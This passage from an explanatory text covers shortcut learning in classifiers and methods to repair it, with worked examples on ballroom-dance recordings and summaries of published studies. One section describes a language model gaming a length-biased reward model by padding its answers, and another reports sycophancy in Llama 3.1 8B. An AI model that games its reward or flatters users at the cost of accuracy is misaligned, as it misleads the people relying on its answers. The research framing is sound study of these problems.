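Reweighting multiplies the loss of each fast rumba and slow jive by 475/25 = 19, so all four groups count equally. Drawing these recordings 19 times as often has the same effect on average. In the weighted data, tempo matches the dance only half the time and no longer helps to predict it. Classifier A's loss becomes (0.05 + 1.60 + 1.00 + 0.05)/4, about 0.68, which is worse than B's 0.40. The developers could also keep only 25 recordings from each group, but they would discard 900 of the 1,000.

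Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains the network on whichever group currently has the highest loss. It looks for

min over *θ* of [ max over *g* of *L*(*g*, *θ*) ],

where *θ* stands for the network's internal numbers and *L*(*g*, *θ*) for its average loss on group *g*. Classifier A's highest loss is 1.60 and B's is 0.40, so group DRO also prefers B. In practice, the procedure updates the network on every group at each step, with larger weights for groups that have had high losses. A common version adds *C*/√*n* to the loss of a group with *n* examples, where *C* is a constant that the developers choose. This adds 0.2*C* for the groups of 25 and about 0.05*C* for the groups of 475, because a low loss on a few examples is less likely to carry over to new ones.

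Both methods can fail if the network memorises the 50 exceptions. The loss is then near zero in every group, however the groups are weighted, and the network can keep using tempo for the other 950 recordings. Developers therefore combine group DRO with a strong penalty on large network weights, or stop training early. They also need to know which group each training example belongs to.

Last-layer retraining needs fewer of these labels. The final layer of most classifiers computes a weighted sum of the features from earlier layers. If the network has learned features for both rhythm and tempo, its developers can keep those features and refit only the final weights on data in which the groups are balanced. If it learned only tempo, the simpler cue, the last layer has no rhythm feature to use instead.

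Researchers had reported that retraining the last layer on held-out data sometimes helps even when those data seem as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They first suspected that it helps because the network represents new examples differently from those it has trained on, but their experiments did not support this. Retraining brought no improvement when the held-out data had the same group balance as the training data, but worst-group accuracy rose sharply when the held-out data were better balanced.

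Some methods improve the balance between groups without using group labels. Balancing hair colours in CelebA, for instance, increases the share of blond people, including blond men. Another method weights each held-out example by e^(−*γp*), where *p* is the first network's probability for the correct label and *γ* is a constant. With *γ* = 4, an example with *p* = 0.10 counts 30 times as much as one with *p* = 0.95. If most of the examples that the first network gets wrong are exceptions to the shortcut, this weighting has nearly the same effect as balancing the groups. Hill and colleagues attribute the success of both methods mainly to this indirect balancing.

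### Five repairs with eight exceptions per group

Many published tests of these methods used data with hundreds of exceptions. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared five repairs under harder conditions. Four of their tasks had 800 training and 200 validation images each. These tasks, with each cue in parentheses, were to tell dark squares from bright ones (brightness of the background), smiling faces from others (opacity of a watermark), blond hair from other colours (gender), and cancerous tissue from healthy tissue (a colour cast that differed between hospitals).

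Each task had two versions. In one, the cue matched the label in 98% of the images, so each of the two groups of exceptions had eight training images and two validation images. In the other, the correlation affected only one class, and there was one group of exceptions. In the fifth task, which had 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, a follicle's size was naturally correlated with its stage of development.

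The ordinary networks had high validation accuracy, the usual measure. On the squares, with the cue linked to both classes, the network scored 97.5% on the validation images, but its worst-group accuracy on a balanced test was 1.8%.

Two of the repairs were group DRO and last-layer retraining on balanced data. Two others, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, first find the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the cue. P-ClArC then removes this direction from every example's representation, while RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.

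The fifth repair, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), uses an image generator to alter each picture until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If only the watermark is different, CFKD adds the altered picture to the training data with its original label. The teacher would normally be a human expert, but here it was a network trained on balanced data.

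The table averages the test results over all nine versions of the tasks. The group labels that four of the methods need were correct.

| Repair | Average of the group accuracies | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine versions and came second in two. In the ninth, which used tissue images with the cue linked to one class, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while Group DRO raised it to 75.6%.

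The comparison favours CFKD in some ways. Its teacher had learned from balanced data, which the other methods never received, and Bender had helped to develop CFKD. Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because in most versions it had only 32 images to learn from, all from the original training set. The network usually labelled all 32 correctly already, which left little error to correct. Last-layer retraining did much better on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group and raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%.

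Delzer and Bender also tried to get the group labels with SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps. SpRAy produced no usable labels for four of the nine versions. In one of the other five, only 20% of the images that it assigned to a group of exceptions belonged there.

Settings for each method were also hard to choose, because measured accuracy in a group with two validation images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. For hair colour, this led Delzer and Bender to choose a version of P-ClArC that did worse on the test than another they had tried. So a developer with very few exceptions may do better to collect or create more of them than to look for a better training method.

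### Reward models that prefer long answers

Shortcuts also affect reward models, which developers use to train language models. A reward model gives each answer a score, and the language model learns to produce answers with high scores. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. If it gives the two answers scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

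Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 70% of pairs, perhaps because it tends to contain more useful detail. A reward model that uses only length can fit these choices by scoring the longer answer log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, points higher. A language model trained with this reward model can then raise its score by padding its answers.

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes PRISM, a method that tries to correct for several such cues at once. The researchers measured length and variety of vocabulary directly, and had GPT-4o rate other properties, such as how much an answer flatters the user. For each batch of training examples, PRISM calculates the correlation between the reward and each of these measurements, and adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared correlations. It also requires a slightly larger difference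 in reward when two answers are similar in these respects, because such pairs are better evidence of quality.

On RewardBench, PRISM chose the better answer 87.8% of the time, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model of the same size and 87.0% for the best earlier correction method. On RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads reward models, it averaged 71.0%, against 70.1% for the next best model. But on the hardest third of RM-Bench it scored 46.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so some cue probably still favours the wrong answers.

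Ye and colleagues also report that after the repair, the reward had close to zero correlation with length, tone and flattery, whereas an ordinary reward model's scores had correlated strongly with length. The penalty worked as designed, but the model may still rely on cues that nobody measured, or on length in a way that a simple correlation does not capture. GPT-4o also rated helpfulness, and if the penalty applied to that too, it discouraged part of what the reward should measure.

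### When removing one cue makes another matter more

A common objection to these repairs is that a classifier that can't use one shortcut will use another. Zhiheng Li and colleagues described this problem in 2023 and called it the Whac-A-Mole dilemma. In their photographs of cars, both the background and a nearby object predicted the label, and reducing a classifier's reliance on one increased its errors due to the other.

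In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) worked out when this happens in a simple model where the cues are independent given the label, so their log-odds add, as they did for the rumbas and jives. Suppose that a rhythm reading matches the dance 80% of the time, tempo 90% and instruments 85%. Their weights are log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 and log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. The table shows the total log-odds for recordings in which the rhythm reading is right. The classifier is right if the total is positive.

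| Tempo | Instruments | Nothing removed | Instruments removed | Tempo removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 5.32 | 3.58 | 3.12 | 1.39 |
| Unusual | Typical | 0.92 | −0.81 | 3.12 | 1.39 |
| Typical | Unusual | 1.85 | 3.58 | −0.35 | 1.39 |
| Unusual | Unusual | −2.55 | −0.81 | −0.35 | 1.39 |

Removing the instruments makes the classifier mislabel recordings with an unusual tempo, which it used to label correctly. The weight on tempo has not changed, but the rhythm reading cannot outweigh a misleading tempo without the instruments. In general, removing a cue turns a group's answers from right to wrong if the cue supported the right answer and the group's total was positive but no larger than the cue's weight.

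However, the worst total rises each time the developers remove a cue, from −2.55 to −0.81 or −0.35 and then to 1.39. In this model, the objection holds for some groups but not for the worst one. The developers would not have to remove every cue if instruments matched only 75% of the time. The weight for instruments would then be 1.10, less than the 1.39 for rhythm, so removing tempo would be enough.

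In Alavi's simulations, the formula predicted whether a group would improve or get worse in 99.4% of 19,200 cases. Deep networks trained on images also showed the predicted pattern. But when the cue was removed from only half of the training examples, only 35% of the predicted failures occurred, so a partial repair may behave differently. Alavi's model also leaves out retraining that teaches a network a feature it had previously ignored, which the theory of gradient starvation suggests can happen.

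Language models can have related problems. *Beacon* (2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy. Most of Llama 3.1 8B's errors came from giving in to the emotional framing of a question, so the researchers added an instruction not to do this. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 78.7%. The errors the instruction was meant to prevent rose from about 7.5% of all answers to 14.7%, and a new kind of error, related to tone, accounted for the rest.

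### Repeat the intervention after each repair

Alavi's procedure for finding and removing shortcuts is a loop. The developers edit a suspected cue out of some examples, check that the correct label still applies, and measure how much the classifier's log-odds change. If the log-odds change more than they do after an irrelevant edit, the developers retrain the classifier on examples with the cue randomised. They then test the remaining suspected cues on the new classifier, and stop when removing any of them has no more effect than an irrelevant edit.

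Testers who count changed labels instead of measuring log-odds may stop testing too early. Suppose the concept has a weight of 2 and two shortcuts have weights of 1.5 each. When all three agree, the total is 5. Reversing either shortcut alone lowers the total to 2, so the label stays the same and both shortcuts appear harmless. Reversing both lowers it to −1, and the label changes.

Faulty edits, which accidentally change the correct label, can undermine the repair by training the classifier to treat the concept as unreliable. In Alavi's model, if the rhythm reading is right 80% of the time and a remaining shortcut 75%, the repair fails once more than (0.80 − 0.75)/(2 × 0.80 − 1), or 8.3%, of the edits are faulty. With no shortcuts left, the limit is 50%. For comparison, 6 of the 100 edits that Ravuru and Srivastava checked had changed the label. The limit in the model can be even lower when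 every training example fits the shortcut. In one simulation, a single faulty edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero once the classifier had fitted it, although a penalty on large weights gave some protection.

Automatic editing is not yet as good as editing by hand. A version of the procedure that chose from a library of exact edits did better on Waterbirds and the car photographs than methods that use group labels. When software also had to generate the edits, the procedure did better than ordinary training on five of six benchmarks, but worse than it did with exact edits.

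For a ballroom classifier, the second round should start by repeating the test that exposed the fault, which stretches the whole test set by one factor at a time. Constant accuracy across the factors would mean that the repair has removed the dependence on tempo over that range. If the training data included stretched recordings, the test should use different stretching software, or music generated from scores, because the classifier may have learned to cope with one program's artefacts. The next step is to play each dance's rhythm on another dance's instruments, because a classifier could still achieve a lot without tempo, as Pons and colleagues' network with frequency-only filters shows.

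The classifier may well score lower on ordinary recordings after the repair. In the invented collection of rumbas and jives, its score would fall from 95% to 80% if it used rhythm instead of tempo. The developers need fresh recordings to measure any change, because they have already used the old ones to find the shortcut and choose the repair.
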